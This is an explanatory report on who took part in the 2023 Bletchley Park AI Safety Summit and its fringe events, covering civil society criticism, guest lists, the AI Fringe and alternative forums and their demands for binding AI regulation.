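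There were ordinary reasons for delay in confirming which governments would attend. Leaders change their plans, and UKTN (2023), which noted on 24 October that there was still no official list, pointed to the dispute over inviting China and the German chancellor's reluctance to come. These reasons hardly explain why officials could not name a university or a charity. Because the list was published on the eve of the summit, outsiders could not point out omissions in time for them to be corrected.

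### The 24 preparatory events

The UK government offered consultation to those it had not invited. On the same day as the guest list, it published a summary of its engagement before the summit, which comprised 24 events and involved hundreds of people. It had worked with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute, techUK, the entrepreneurs' network Founders Forum and the British Standards Institution. There were also round tables for chief executives, venture capital firms and think tanks. Ministers attended most of the events.

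The summary calls this "an ambitious and truly inclusive public dialogue". But no union was among the named hosts, and the four partners for the main official events (the two academies, the Turing and techUK) also had places at the summit. Critics also questioned how public the dialogue was. City AM's *Why the next part of the Government’s AI safety plan should be citizen engagement* pointed out that only the question sessions on X and LinkedIn were open to everyone.

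The summary's section on risks to society has one sentence on jobs. In it, officials recorded a concern, among the public and in sectors such as the creative industries, that AI could affect employment "even safely deployed". That qualification includes most of the unions' case, since people can lose their work to a model that passes every safety test. The summary does not develop the point or mention the use of software to manage or dismiss staff.

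Participants said more about bias. They warned that AI could create or perpetuate discrimination, and suggested that social scientists and civil society should help to deal with it. They also brought up regulatory capture. They worried that complicated rules would cost small firms too much and so favour the technology giants, whereas the open letter's signatories feared that the giants would secure rules too weak to restrain them.

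The summary does not show how common any of these opinions were, because officials attributed none of them and warned that a view might come from many participants or only one. However, one of the hosts kept its own record. *Possibilities of AI for the public good* (2023), by the British Academy and the UK technology department (DSIT), summarises a private meeting on 12 October between DSIT officials and experts in the humanities and social sciences. The experts warned that focusing on "speculative, long-term risks" might make people think nobody was dealing with present ones. They recalled the backlash against genetically modified crops, which they blamed partly on poor public engagement. They wanted policymakers to learn how people encountered AI in daily life, including how it affected their work opportunities.

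The official summary is milder. It reports broad agreement with the frontier risks on the summit's agenda and notes that participants raised other risks, but it omits the academics' warning that the choice of emphasis could itself do damage.

Officials promised to use the four main events in planning the summit, which is hard to reconcile with the dates. The government published the programme on 16 October, five days after the Alan Turing Institute's event and four days after the British Academy's. The techUK event was on 17 October and the Royal Society's on 25 October, so neither could have affected the published sessions.

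Officials had at first left both bias and automation to other forums. By mid-October, the UK government had listed bias and global inequality among the topics for the roundtable on frontier AI and society, but it had not added automation, and there was no session on work. Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, told Perrigo that the scope had appeared to shift towards nearer-term risks late in the process, which she welcomed. PoliticsHome's *AI Experts Find Rishi Sunak And Elon Musk Interview "Depressing"* reported that Jack Stilgoe, a policy lead for the research programme Responsible AI UK, also saw "some listening" to early complaints that the summit reflected a narrow range of interests.

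The cause of the change is less clear. The summer's criticism and Michelle Donelan's meeting with civil society groups came early enough to have influenced it, as did the government's talks with other countries, some of which cared about bias for their own reasons. The preparatory events are less likely to have caused it because they started so late. When the government described what it had already done with the views it collected, it cited the new AI Safety Institute, whose remit included bias, but nothing on jobs.

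### Inside the roundtables

The number of organisations does not show who spoke, for how long or to what effect. The official list gives neither individual names nor the number of people each organisation sent. Since about 150 people represented 120 organisations and the host, most organisations can have sent only one person. The eight roundtables on 1 November were held four at a time, with delegates divided among them, so a charity with one delegate could join at most two.

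Civil society and academia were well represented among the roundtable chairs, which the count does not show. The UK government's notes name eight chairs, of whom four came from the list of 46 and none was a company executive. Marietje Schaake of Stanford led the discussion of risks to society, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the one on sudden leaps in capability. Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profits, chaired the session on national policy, and Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, chaired the one on international action. The other four chairs were three ministers and the British government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean.

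The published notes of the eight sessions include several of the outsiders' themes but never mention jobs, workers or unions. Schaake's group wanted tests of AI models to take account of the models' effects on society and how people use them in practice. It also called for citizens to be involved, including through places on government advisory boards, some of them for young people. McLean's group warned against the concentration of power that had come with the internet. Reporting back at the end of the day, she put inclusivity last "because it's the most important" and asked, "Whose conversation is this?" According to Computer Weekly, she said governments needed to learn to hear the public as well as consult it.

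Some attendees also wanted the summits to include more people and topics. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch minister for digital affairs, told Computer Weekly that she would like more trade unions, workers and "ordinary people" at future summits, because AI was going to change the workplace and healthcare. She also wanted more voices from the Global South. Her requests were close to those of the letter's signatories. No organisation of data labellers attended, but Chinasa Okolo of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, complained to Scientific American that the main conversations left out the harm done to these workers, who sort and mark the material used to train models. She called them arguably the most essential workers in AI development.

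The press could not enter the roundtables, so outsiders have only the chairs' notes and what participants chose to tell reporters. Marda, who attended, told Perrigo that most of the important decisions were "pretty opaque to us". If she was right, inviting more groups would not by itself have resolved the complaint. The declaration, for example, came out on the morning of 1 November, before any roundtable had reported.

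Other guests were much more satisfied. In Partnership on AI's *UK AI Safety Summit*, Finlay praised a "remarkable civil society contingent" and wrote that listening to it had shown that including civil society was smart as well as good. She added that such gatherings always reminded her of who was missing. Her view deserves somewhat less weight because she had chaired a session and her organisation works by bringing companies and charities together.

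Ciaran Martin, a professor at the Blavatnik School of Government and former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day. In *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, published by the school, he asked whether the right people had been there. His answer was partly "of course not", because the necessary discussion was far larger than a hundred or so people could hold. But he found a wide range of expert opinion and a better balance of men and women than at most technology events, and he thought China's presence was crucial. He believed the realistic alternative was no summit at all, since nobody else had offered to host a better one. That is a good defence of holding the summit but a weaker one of its guest list, because adding a union leader to a gathering that had already grown from 100 people to 150 would not have endangered it.

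### The attendees' statement

On the first day of the summit, twelve of the organisations and individuals inside issued a joint statement. The Ada Lovelace Institute published it under the title of a "post-summit" communiqué, although a day of talks remained. Scientific American reported eleven organisations. The text itself carries the names of seven organisations and five people:

- **Organisations:** the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, REAL ML and Responsible AI UK.
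- **Individuals:** Camille Francois of Columbia University, Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, Chinasa Okolo of Brookings, Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, and the Mozilla Foundation, and Marietje Schaake of Stanford.

All of them were connected to an entry on the official list. Schaake had chaired a roundtable that same day, so one of the government's public critics was also one of the people it had given the most responsibility.

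The signatories mainly demanded enforceable rules covering the full range of AI risks, starting with those that already affected the public. They wanted governments to enforce existing laws first, then add new ones where they found gaps. The new laws should require independent testing at every stage of an AI system's development and use, make someone liable when a system does harm, give those harmed a means of redress, and let regulators impose penalties. The signatories argued that voluntary measures had not worked, and that cars, aircraft and medicines showed safety rules were compatible with innovation.

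Alexandra Reeve Givens, who ran the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Scientific American she feared that a narrow focus on long-term safety might distract politicians and companies from how AI was already affecting people's rights. The signatories called action on present harms "critical groundwork" for dealing with dangers that might come later, which they did not ask governments to ignore. The open letter had made the same claim, but the signatories supported it a little better, writing that a society without the laws, institutions and powers to handle current problems would be unprepared for future ones.

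They then set three priorities for international work and for any new institutes the summit might produce. The first was to stop treating AI safety as purely a matter of laboratory science. Researchers should study systems where people use them, and should be free to conclude that AI is the wrong tool for a task. For example, a program that ranks benefit claims for investigation may look accurate in a laboratory, but its effect on claimants also depends on whether officials check its suggestions, how long payments stop during an investigation and whether claimants can appeal.

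The signatories' second point was independence from industry. They said companies should not "assign and mark their own homework". Sunak used nearly the same phrase, and so did van Huffelen, who compared the companies presenting their safety policies to schoolchildren. The signatories thought independence required regulators and researchers to set the terms on which evaluators got access to models, but the British government was negotiating those terms with the companies. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the access agreements were "hugely complex" because of commercial, security and intellectual property concerns. The government had not asked for the models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, because it thought it could do its tests without them.

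The signatories' third priority was to act on what was already known. They thought more research would be useful in some areas, but that the existing evidence of harm justified compulsory transparency and testing immediately. A week later, Emran Mian, the senior official who appeared with Clifford, gave the committee the opposite view, saying the government did not think an AI bill was necessary because it had not yet seen evidence that regulators lacked the powers they needed. He cited the Information Commissioner, who had already taken enforcement action over AI and data protection.

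Greg Clark, who chaired the committee, gave him an awkward example. Britain had a voluntary standard for public bodies to disclose how they used algorithms, and more than a year after its launch they had issued only six reports. This is good evidence for the signatories' general point, at least on transparency. Their case on testing was less complete. They did not say which systems should need testing, who would do it or what result would keep a product off the market, and nobody had settled how to test the most advanced models.

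The signatories also admitted that they offered only "the perspectives of a limited few", because the government had invited only a small part of the civil society groups working on AI. They asked for more voices, particularly from outside the Global North, and warned that treating a narrow section of industry as the main experts would concentrate power further. This strengthened the complaint of the groups left out, since those invited were saying that their own presence was not enough.

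AI Now and Mozilla both signed the open letter to Sunak and appeared on his guest list, so they were criticising a selection that had favoured them. Accepting an invitation evidently did not commit a guest to approving of the summit, though a government can also cite the critics it invites as proof of openness. Mian did something similar when he told MPs that the published guests did not fit the picture of a civil society interested in only one category of risk.

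The statement partly supports him on that point. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, works on extreme risks, including those from advanced AI, but it signed a text about benefit decisions, workplace software and biometric checks on migrants. An organisation that thinks a catastrophe is possible can still prefer binding law to promises, and may prefer it more for that reason. But the centre was the only one of the six AI safety groups in the table to sign. Whether the other five disagreed or were never asked is unknown.

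### Civil society on the second day

The summit's second day had its own invitation list. Clifford told the committee that Sunak's sessions were only for "like-minded" countries, while ministers from all 28 countries met separately under Donelan. To choose companies, officials started with the seven that had made safety commitments to the White House that summer. They added the French company Mistral, to represent models that anyone can download, and Elon Musk's xAI.

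Sunak's part of the day included a few people from civil society, although the programme had promised "a small group of governments, companies and experts" and Byline Times had concluded that civil society would be absent. *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (The National, 2023) said he would discuss priorities for the next five years with senior figures from governments and the United Nations in the morning. Companies joined the second session, along with people from academia and civil society, according to eNCA. The AI Now Institute describes Kak as "one of three civil society representatives at the summit table" but does not name the other two.

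Kak spoke about economic power. In her remarks, published in full as *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (Kak, 2023), she challenged the assumption that larger models would always be more capable and that the industry must therefore keep building them. She argued that each increase in size raised demand for resources that few companies controlled. Nvidia had a near monopoly on the chips, Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominated computing services, and large technology firms held the best data. A race to build bigger models would strengthen the companies that were already strongest. It would also leave whole economies dependent on a few suppliers, a danger that she said financial regulators had noticed.

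Her argument complicates the case for the testing deal that Sunak announced the same day. A government can examine the models of nine or ten developers far more easily than those of hundreds, which gives safety officials some reason to be comfortable with a concentrated industry. Kak wanted future summits to contest that concentration and cited early steps by American and British officials on competition in AI. She did not say how governments would test a larger number of powerful models. She welcomed the move towards independent testing before release but called the companies' voluntary consensus "fragile" until legislators put it into law. She also asked what would happen to systems already in public use, and called for enforceable consequences whenever a test found something harmful.

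The day's results gave her little of what she wanted. The UK government's statement on testing lists governments and developers as the parties and does not mention civil society. Governments said they would work with the private sector and "other relevant sectors", which leaves them free to decide who is relevant. The UK government's summary of the summit is closer to her position. It says several participants thought the voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing, and some suggested treating models as dangerous until their makers had shown them to be safe. Officials put these among the more ambitious ideas for later summits. The UK government's notes on the ministers' parallel talks mention academia and civil society once, as partners who would help countries to "reap the benefits" of AI.

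Kak told the leaders and executives that hers was one of "woefully few civil society voices in the room". She said that the conversation benefited from many perspectives, but that people who represented public interests should lead it because companies had a direct stake in the outcome. She hoped the next summits, in South Korea and France, would take place in "a very different room", with more of the people affected by AI. Six days later an MP asked Clifford whether those summits would be about safety or about AI more widely. He replied that the government had proposed them as safety summits, but that the hosts would decide.

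## The AI Fringe at the British Library

People without an invitation to Bletchley Park could register for the AI Fringe, a week of talks and panels in London from 30 October to 3 November 2023. In Britain, a fringe is the unofficial programme around a festival or party conference. The AI Fringe was independent of the government, but its organisers said they wanted to complement the summit. Their partners included Google DeepMind, which took part in the summit, and Mozilla, which had signed the open letter criticising it.

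### Organisers, partners and money

Milltown Partners, a communications firm, organised the Fringe, according to Gina Neff's *AI Safety Summit Diary* (2023) and the firm's own *AI Fringe x techUK*, an invitation to a later event. Neff, who ran a research centre on technology and democracy at Cambridge, spoke at the Fringe and wrote about it day by day. Faculty's *The first AI Fringe* (2023) describes the company, a British AI business that worked with OpenAI, as a "founding partner".

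The AI Fringe's own report, *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, came out in early 2024 and lists 24 partners. By type, they are:

| Kind of organisation | Number | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10 | Accenture, Barclays, Bureau Bureau, Clifford Chance, Faculty, Ginkgo Bioworks, Google DeepMind, Milltown Partners, Phoenix Court, Workday |
| Charities, policy institutes and campaigns | 6 | Ada Lovelace Institute, Center for Democracy & Technology, Colorintech, Institute for the Future of Work, Mozilla, Open Data Institute |
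| Academies and research bodies | 4 | Alan Turing Institute, British Academy, Responsible AI UK, Royal Academy of Engineering |
| Business associations | 2 | Startup Coalition, techUK |
| Other | 2 | British Standards Institution, Partnership on AI |

Half of the 24 partners were companies or bodies that represent them, though Google DeepMind was the only one building frontier models. No partner was a trade union. At least nine partners also had a place at Bletchley Park, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK. None of the open letter's three coordinators was listed as a partner, although one of them, Connected by Data, helped edit the report with the Ada Lovelace Institute, Faculty, Milltown Partners and Responsible AI UK.

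The report does not say who paid for the week, including whether Google DeepMind, Accenture or Barclays gave money, or whether Milltown Partners charged for its work. Partners contributed in kind. The Open Data Institute (ODI) supplied speakers and hosted panels, and Phoenix Court, a venture capital group, lent its premises for a discussion of responsible AI. Phoenix Court's *Responsible AI as part of the AI Fringe* (2023) says that Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute led that session, in partnership with another investor, Radical Ventures. A panel of citizens who attended had separate support from the Mozilla Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and two university programmes. The organisers ought to have published the funding details, because the event offered an alternative to a company-heavy summit.

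### Five days of talks

The main venue was the Knowledge Centre at the British Library, near King's Cross. Smith (2023), in *AI Fringe*, lists a theme for each day:

- **30 October:** AI for everyone
- **31 October:** defining AI safety in practice
- **1 November:** AI, biology, people, culture and climate
- **2 November:** work, safety, law and democracy
- **3 November:** what next for AI

Other events took place elsewhere in London and in Manchester. King's College London's *AI Fringe hosts King's artificial intelligence experts* (2023) mentions two at the college's Science Gallery, one on whether AI can fix climate change and one on fairness and privacy.

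The speakers held a wide range of views on AI. On the first day Marc Warner, the head of Faculty, debated the hype about AI with Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who writes about privacy. According to ODI's *Sir Nigel Shadbolt at the AI Fringe* (2023), they agreed that people should have the final authority over decisions. Véliz wanted companies and funders to spend far more on AI ethics, and regulators to require it. Isabelle Doran of the Association of Photographers called creative workers "the canaries in the AI coal mine". Later in the week, officials from the competition, communications, finance and data protection regulators discussed how they worked together on AI, according to the forum through which they cooperate (DRCF, 2023).

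Several speakers compared AI with aviation. Chloe Smith, a Conservative MP who had been technology secretary when Sunak announced the summit, said AI needed to become as safe as air travel. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at Edinburgh, replied in effect that safety rules had made flying safe without stopping innovation. The attendees' statement made the same comparison that week. The ODI's highlights also include Matt Clifford assuring listeners that they need not fear a future of "killer robots".

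The report gives no figures for the audience, in the room or online. For one listed event, an evening on AI and research, Digital Science's *FuturePub London* records that the first 250 tickets sold out and about 180 people came, including civil servants, researchers, health workers and start-up founders. The Fringe's organisers put recordings of the main sessions online, which made it far easier to follow from outside than the roundtables at Bletchley Park.

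### The sessions on work

On 2 November the Fringe spent a morning on work, which had no session at the summit. According to the programme in the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *AI Fringe Day 4* (2023), the morning would explore how innovation and work could "advance together". The listed speakers came from Lloyds Banking Group, Faculty, the Raspberry Pi computer business, the Equality and Human Rights Commission (a regulator), the CIPD (the professional body for human resources managers) and the Institute for the Future of Work (a research charity). No union was listed, so the audience heard from nobody elected by workers.

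Neff's panel discussed how AI would change the skills people need over the next decade. She wrote that its members saw large regional differences in skills and readiness for AI, and wanted investment in social as well as technical infrastructure. Wilson Wong of the CIPD said that people and companies were asking themselves, "Is all of this up to me?" Neff answered that, without meaningful regulation, the risks of frontier models fall on everyone else. This links the summit's subject to the unions' concerns, because a small employer that buys a tool built on a frontier model cannot test the model and may still be held responsible for its effects on staff.

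A second panel dealt with training. Samuel Hanes of Faculty expected generative AI to change everything from writing code to managing a team. Faculty's preview cited a World Economic Forum estimate that 44 per cent of workers' skills would be disrupted within five years. Anne-Marie Imafidon, who runs Stemettes, an organisation that encourages girls into science and technology, asked how to build skills for a world nobody yet knows.

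The programme and Neff's account are mostly about skills and readiness. The open letter was about power, for example whether an employer may let software dismiss someone and whether that person can find out why. Training does little to help a driver whose account an algorithm has closed. The Fringe did, however, bring work into the week's discussion. According to Stone's *Have you had a play yet?*, a digital inclusion charity joined panels on the future of work at the Shard and on skills in Manchester, and attended an event on "good work" at the British Academy. The citizens' panel also heard the morning's sessions at the library, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023).

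### Under-represented communities

The organisers had promised a platform for "all communities", including those historically given little say. A first-day panel asked how to stop AI from entrenching privilege and widening gaps in society. The speakers were Harriet Harman, a Labour MP who chaired the Fawcett Society, a women's equality charity; Adrian Joseph, a board member of the insurer Direct Line; and Linda Bonyo, a Kenyan lawyer who founded the Lawyers Hub.

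Harman had opened the Fringe by pointing out that the Online Safety Act had taken a decade to produce, while ChatGPT had passed 150 million users in 11 months. She argued that the country should check datasets for bias and treat them as infrastructure, as it had learned to treat broadband and childcare. She also wanted more women to help decide how new technology is built and used.

In her diary entry for that day, Neff recalls Bonyo describing her own efforts to get into Britain and then asking about the other 10,000 African lawyers who could not get a visa. The question was awkward for an event that prided itself on openness, because people who could not enter the country could not use its free tickets. They could listen to recordings but not question the panel. Bonyo returned to the subject of exclusion at the ODI's annual conference on 7 November, where she said that civil society was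 too often locked out of discussions of technology. The ODI, a partner in the Fringe, said its conference was a chance to elevate voices that the previous week's events had left unheard. The conference drew more than 800 people from over 80 countries.

Another session looked at exclusion within Britain. Martha Lane Fox, an internet entrepreneur, hosted a discussion in which Responsible AI UK reported on its consultations around the country. Neff, who led the programme's strategy group, saw a risk that discussions of responsible AI would ignore regional economies. Caitlin Bentley of King's College London chaired a panel on the exclusion of women from AI.

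Emma Stone of the Good Things Foundation, a digital inclusion charity, said that people who are barely online leave few traces in the data used to train models, so the models may serve them badly. She also hoped that tools such as ChatGPT could make the internet easier for them to use. The charity's panel on this question included the heads of two community organisations that help people get online and Accenture's British lead on AI. The panel was closer to the experience of the people affected than most of the week's discussions, although the speakers were still people who ran the services.

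### What the three sectors asked for

The Fringe's report has separate chapters for academia, civil society and industry, and one for the citizens' panel. Responsible AI UK worked with the Alan Turing Institute and other academics on the first. The Ada Lovelace Institute edited the second from the views of six named organisations. Faculty edited the third, which does not name its contributors. Each sector's chapter carries a disclaimer that its contents cannot be attributed to any particular organisation. Their main requests were:

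| Subject | Academia | Civil society | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Laws for particular uses, such as policing, and standards for data, privacy and energy use | An act of Parliament that gives regulators new powers and puts duties on those who make and use AI | Rules that vary by use and risk, written with industry, and better-resourced regulators |
| Work | Training in the use of AI, and a publicly funded body to study good work | A strategy for work, and immediate consultation on a bill about AI in the workplace | Visas for skilled staff, training and AI literacy |
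| AI Safety Institute | No request | A wider remit covering all types of model and their effects at work | No request |

The three agreed more on regulation than the table suggests. The industry contributors argued that businesses trade with each other because the law makes behaviour predictable, and that unclear rules on AI undermine that trust. They wanted regulators to take the lead, broadly accepted the government's plan to work through existing regulators, and supported a right to redress for people harmed by AI decisions. The civil society contributors went further mainly on the form of the rules. They considered voluntary codes like those discussed at the summit ineffective, and wanted regulators to be able to demand information about AI systems and enforce decisions by law.

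They also differed over who should carry the burden. The industry contributors suggested that if people understood AI better, the government could rely less on "one-size-fits-all" regulation. This is a partial yes to Wong's question. That approach may work for someone choosing a chatbot, but job applicants cannot choose which program reads their applications, however much they know about AI.

The civil society contributors' views on work were the closest to the unions'. They asked ministers to consult workers and their representatives about AI, and to prepare a bill on algorithmic systems at work. The TUC's own bill followed within months. The academics wanted AI to support human ability and creativity, but said little about employers' duties. The industry contributors focused mainly on the supply of skilled people.

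Only the civil society contributors discussed the AI Safety Institute. They thought a focus on "frontier AI" left out many systems that affect people's lives, including tools the government had just introduced to advise the public on pensions and tax. Like the signatories of the attendees' statement, they wanted researchers to study models in the places where people use them, such as hospitals and government offices. But when the government renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would concentrate on serious security risks and would not work on bias.

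Contributors to the industry chapter made almost exactly the same complaint as the open letter's signatories, that talk of exceptional future scenarios drew attention away from AI's effects on daily life. But their goal was wider adoption of AI, so they wanted the government to address everyday worries, and they recommended publicising successful uses in public services.

### The claim about the white paper

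The report's unsigned foreword claims some success. It welcomes the way the government's February 2024 response to the consultation on its AI white paper reflected issues raised at the Fringe, such as bias and discrimination, privacy and data protection, and skills and training.

The word "reflected" is accurate, but it is weak evidence that the Fringe influenced the response. The government's March 2023 white paper had included fairness among its five principles for regulators, so the government was already considering bias and data protection. The consultation closed on 21 June, more than four months before the Fringe began. Stronger evidence would be a proposal from Fringe speakers that ministers had previously rejected or overlooked but then included in the response.

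The foreword contains no such case, and the government did not grant civil society's largest request. It kept to its plan of letting existing regulators apply the principles without a new law, and gave them £10 million to improve their knowledge of AI. It accepted that the developers of the most capable models would probably need binding rules eventually, but Sunak had already said so at the summit.

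### Complement or counter-event

The organisers described the Fringe as a complement to the summit. Before it began, Angie Ma, a co-founder of Faculty, said that the government was right to focus the summit on the most recent advances, and that only so many people could fit in the room. She said the Fringe would "complement and add to" the summit's topics. Some speakers disputed the government's choice of subject or guests, but the Fringe as a body did not.

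In contrast to the Fringe, the AI and Society Forum, a separate gathering on 31 October, was for campaigners and others without large institutions behind them. Its founder, Rachel Coldicutt (2023), wrote in *AI Safety is a Social Problem* that civil society groups had spent the summer trying to open up the summit, and that by early October they had clearly failed. The two events still overlapped. Coldicutt was due to speak on the Good Things Foundation's panel, and her organisation Promising Trouble contributed to the Fringe's report.

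The Fringe arguably absorbed dissent. Critics of the summit received a stage, a respectful audience and a chapter in a report, while governments and companies made their decisions fifty miles away. The organisers had no formal means of putting what they heard before the roundtables. They produced no joint demand for ministers to accept or refuse, and their report's stated aim was "not to decide any of these issues". Google DeepMind could take part in the summit's decisions and also appear as a patron of the wider debate. Social events that week further blurred the line between the summit and the Fringe. After the second day, Neff went to what she called the afterparty at Google DeepMind's headquarters, where Michelle Donelan gave a speech. Two days later, the company's head of policy co-hosted a small dinner for people who had attended the summit and the Fringe.

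In the Fringe's defence, the critics kept speaking out. Connected by Data helped to release the open letter on the morning the Fringe opened, and brought its citizens' panel to the British Library the next day. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the Center for Democracy & Technology and Responsible AI UK were partners in the Fringe and signed the attendees' statement calling for binding rules. The civil society chapter calls existing regulation "insufficient", in a publication that lists Google DeepMind among the event's partners. The public could also question or listen to people who would otherwise have talked mainly to each other, including the regulators who already had powers over AI.

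The Fringe widened the discussion of AI without giving participants any part in the summit's decisions, and its existence made a small summit easier to defend. The charge that it absorbed dissent therefore has some force as a claim about institutions. On this evidence, though, it did not quiet the critics, who were as outspoken as before.

### Later editions

The Fringe returned on 5 June 2024, two weeks after the summit in Seoul, but only for half a day. Smith's *AI Fringe 2024* (2024) describes two panels, one on the past year's progress in AI safety and one on responsible and trustworthy AI, and a closing address about the next summit, in France. Speakers from Britain, South Korea and France took part. Neff was again on a panel and again called for more citizens and civil society groups to be included, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Developing and Deploying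 AI* (2024).

For the 2026 New Delhi summit, Milltown Partners and techUK arranged a panel discussion and drinks in London with people from civil society, industry, academia and the government who had been in India. The invitation offered guests a chance to meet "fellow leaders" in AI policy and practice. This was a much narrower audience than in 2023, when the organisers had planned a week of events for "all communities".

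## The AI and Society Forum and other alternative events

About 150 people met at the AI and Society Forum on 31 October 2023 at the Wellcome Collection, a museum and library in London, to discuss AI's effects on society and write their own agendas for the Bletchley Park summit. The Forum was one of several events that week whose organisers opposed the government's plans more openly than the AI Fringe's organisers did. The organisers of the Forum and of an online People's AI Summit wanted governments to deal with harms that AI was already causing, while other groups held talks and protests because they thought ministers were doing too little to prevent human extinction.

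### A day at the Wellcome Collection

Careful Industries, a consultancy that studies the social effects of technology, hosted the Forum, and Promising Trouble, a linked organisation that promotes community control of technology, produced it. Rachel Coldicutt led both. The organisers sold T-shirts with the Forum's slogan, "let's make AI work for 8 billion people not 8 billionaires", in aid of Save the Children's Gaza appeal.

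When she announced the Forum, Coldicutt argued that AI safety is mainly a matter of power, though technologists tend to present it as a technical puzzle. Whoever sets global rules for AI will have global power, she wrote, so AI safety is a question for the whole of society. She offered 154 free tickets and hoped to attract campaigners and "experts by experience", people who know a system because it has affected them. According to the Forum's registration page, the organisers divided the tickets among several groups, including funders and businesses, so that people under-represented at the week's other events could come. Even so, a delivery driver or warehouse worker would have found it hard to spend a whole Tuesday in central London.

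Two weeks after the AI and Society Forum, Coldicutt (2023) reported in *Let's Make AI Work for 8 Billion People Not 8 Billionaires* that it had 40 contributors and 18 sessions. The contributors discussed racial bias, automation in education, the use of AI at borders and in the justice system, global inequality, and how money and power flow through the technology industry. They also discussed labour organising, whereas the Fringe's morning on work dealt mostly with skills.

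Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who audits the data used to train AI, gave a keynote speech. Some of its themes reappeared in a paper she wrote with colleagues about how hateful material grows along with the datasets behind generative AI. If they are right, building ever larger models, the summit's subject, can also worsen present harms, so it makes less sense to discuss the two problems in different forums.

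Ed Husic, Australia's minister for industry and science, came for what Coldicutt called a "side conversation". His government was attending the summit, but she did not claim that he took any of the Forum's proposals there.

### Writing another agenda for Bletchley Park

Connected by Data, one of the open letter's coordinators, ran a 45-minute workshop at the Forum in which people planned the summit they would have preferred. Freeguard's *What would an alternative AI Summit look like?* describes the exercise. It began with twelve challenges from *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), an interim report by MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. These included bias, privacy, misinformation, access to data and computing power, the effect on work, and existential risk. The organisers added the environment, democracy, people power and competition.

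Participants felt that the MPs' twelve challenges were about things, not people. They suggested eight more subjects, including equity, regulatory capture, economic growth, "snake oil" and hidden labour, and each person then voted for one to develop. None of the MPs' challenges was among the five winners. The organisers had proposed two of the five, people power and democracy, and participants had suggested the other three. The vote also left AI's effect on work without its own session, a day after the open letter had complained that the government was sidelining workers.

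Each group chose the headline it wanted its summit to produce, then discussed what should happen before and after the event:

| Subject | Headline | Main ideas |
|---|---|---|
| People power | "Innovation in people over tech" | Citizens' juries, access to leaders, education for young people, companies run as cooperatives |
| Equity | "AI playing field levelled" | Open foundation models, guaranteed data rights, computing power as a basic utility, transfer of intellectual property to communities, big tech as "public tech" |
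| Democracy | None recorded | A treaty on regulatory standards, a non-military "NATO for AI" |
| Regulatory capture | Britain leads the world in regulating for people and planet before profit | A government "AI human rights framework", agreement with other countries |
| Economic growth | Everyone should benefit from the growth AI brings | Stable growth, more free time, attention to people whose jobs AI displaces |

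The citizens' juries would have been the easiest proposal for a host to adopt. A government can recruit and brief a small group of the public within weeks and give it an hour on the programme, and Connected by Data was running such a panel in London that same week. The British government could also have published a human rights framework on its own. But the group did not say what the framework should contain, and a vague one would have added little to the general language on human rights in the Bletchley Declaration.

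Negotiating a treaty takes longer than two days, but a summit can start the process. The Council of Europe was already drafting its convention on AI, human rights and democracy, so the democracy group could have asked ministers to strengthen that text. The proposed "NATO for AI" was harder to reconcile with the summit because its supporters feared a world led by Chinese AI, and Sunak had invited China. His second-day sessions, which were only for "like-minded" countries, came closest to the idea, but they produced a voluntary testing arrangement rather than an alliance.

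The equity group had the boldest ideas, but a summit could have agreed to few of them. Its members joked that the world should not be run by "Five Guys", using the name of a burger chain to refer to the handful of men at the top of the industry. Governments can pay for public computing power, but turning large companies into public bodies or giving their intellectual property to communities would require national laws and probably years of argument over compensation. By contrast, ministers could have accepted the economic growth group's aim at once because it committed them to nothing, and the Bletchley Declaration already contained similar words about inclusive growth.

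The 45-minute workshop was too short to produce a draft treaty. Its organisers sensibly assumed that a summit is one part of a longer process and that much of the important work happens beforehand. Campaigners who want a different result therefore need to influence officials months in advance, as Coldicutt and others had tried to do over the summer.

At the end, participants each summed up their advice to the Bletchley Park summit in about five words. The answers included "Safety is the bare minimum", "Please make this work well" and "Resist AI". Even these critics of the summit disagreed about whether to improve AI or oppose it.

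### The People's AI Summit

The Citizens, the non-profit that had pressed officials for the guest list, led a coalition that held the People's AI Summit online on the afternoon of 30 October. The Citizens' *The People’s AI Summit* names the broadcaster Stephanie Hare as moderator and lists eight speakers, including Safiya Noble, who studies bias in search engines; Carsten Jung, an economist at the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank; Gale Anne Hurd, the producer of *The Terminator*; and Cori Crider of Foxglove, a group that takes technology companies to court. Crider told Sunak to stop "rabbiting on about killer robots".

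The coalition's press release, The Citizens' *AI Experts, Civil Society, Advocates and Tech Leaders Call Out AI Safety* (2023), made four demands:

- real competition in AI, to break up monopolies
- regulation that puts privacy and safety first
- strict oversight to prevent discrimination
- emergency measures by the big platforms against AI-generated election disinformation

Some participants proposed specific measures under these broad headings. On competition, Crider cited Molly Russell, a British teenager who took her own life after Instagram's algorithm had shown her posts about self-harm. Crider argued that people who cut themselves on a bad can opener can buy another brand, but social media users have few alternatives, so the platforms' owners can ignore fines. She wanted Sunak to resist lobbying against the Digital Markets Bill, a domestic measure that would give regulators more power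 over dominant firms. Parliament passed the bill in May 2024.

IPPR proposed an Advanced AI Monitoring Hub, an agency with access to the most important AI infrastructure. Sunak had announced his AI Safety Institute four days earlier, but it could test companies' models only with their agreement. The Real Facebook Oversight Board (2023), a group of academics and campaigners who monitor Meta independently, went further in its policy platform, calling for an independent authority to license high-risk AI products and for compulsory watermarks on AI-generated political adverts.

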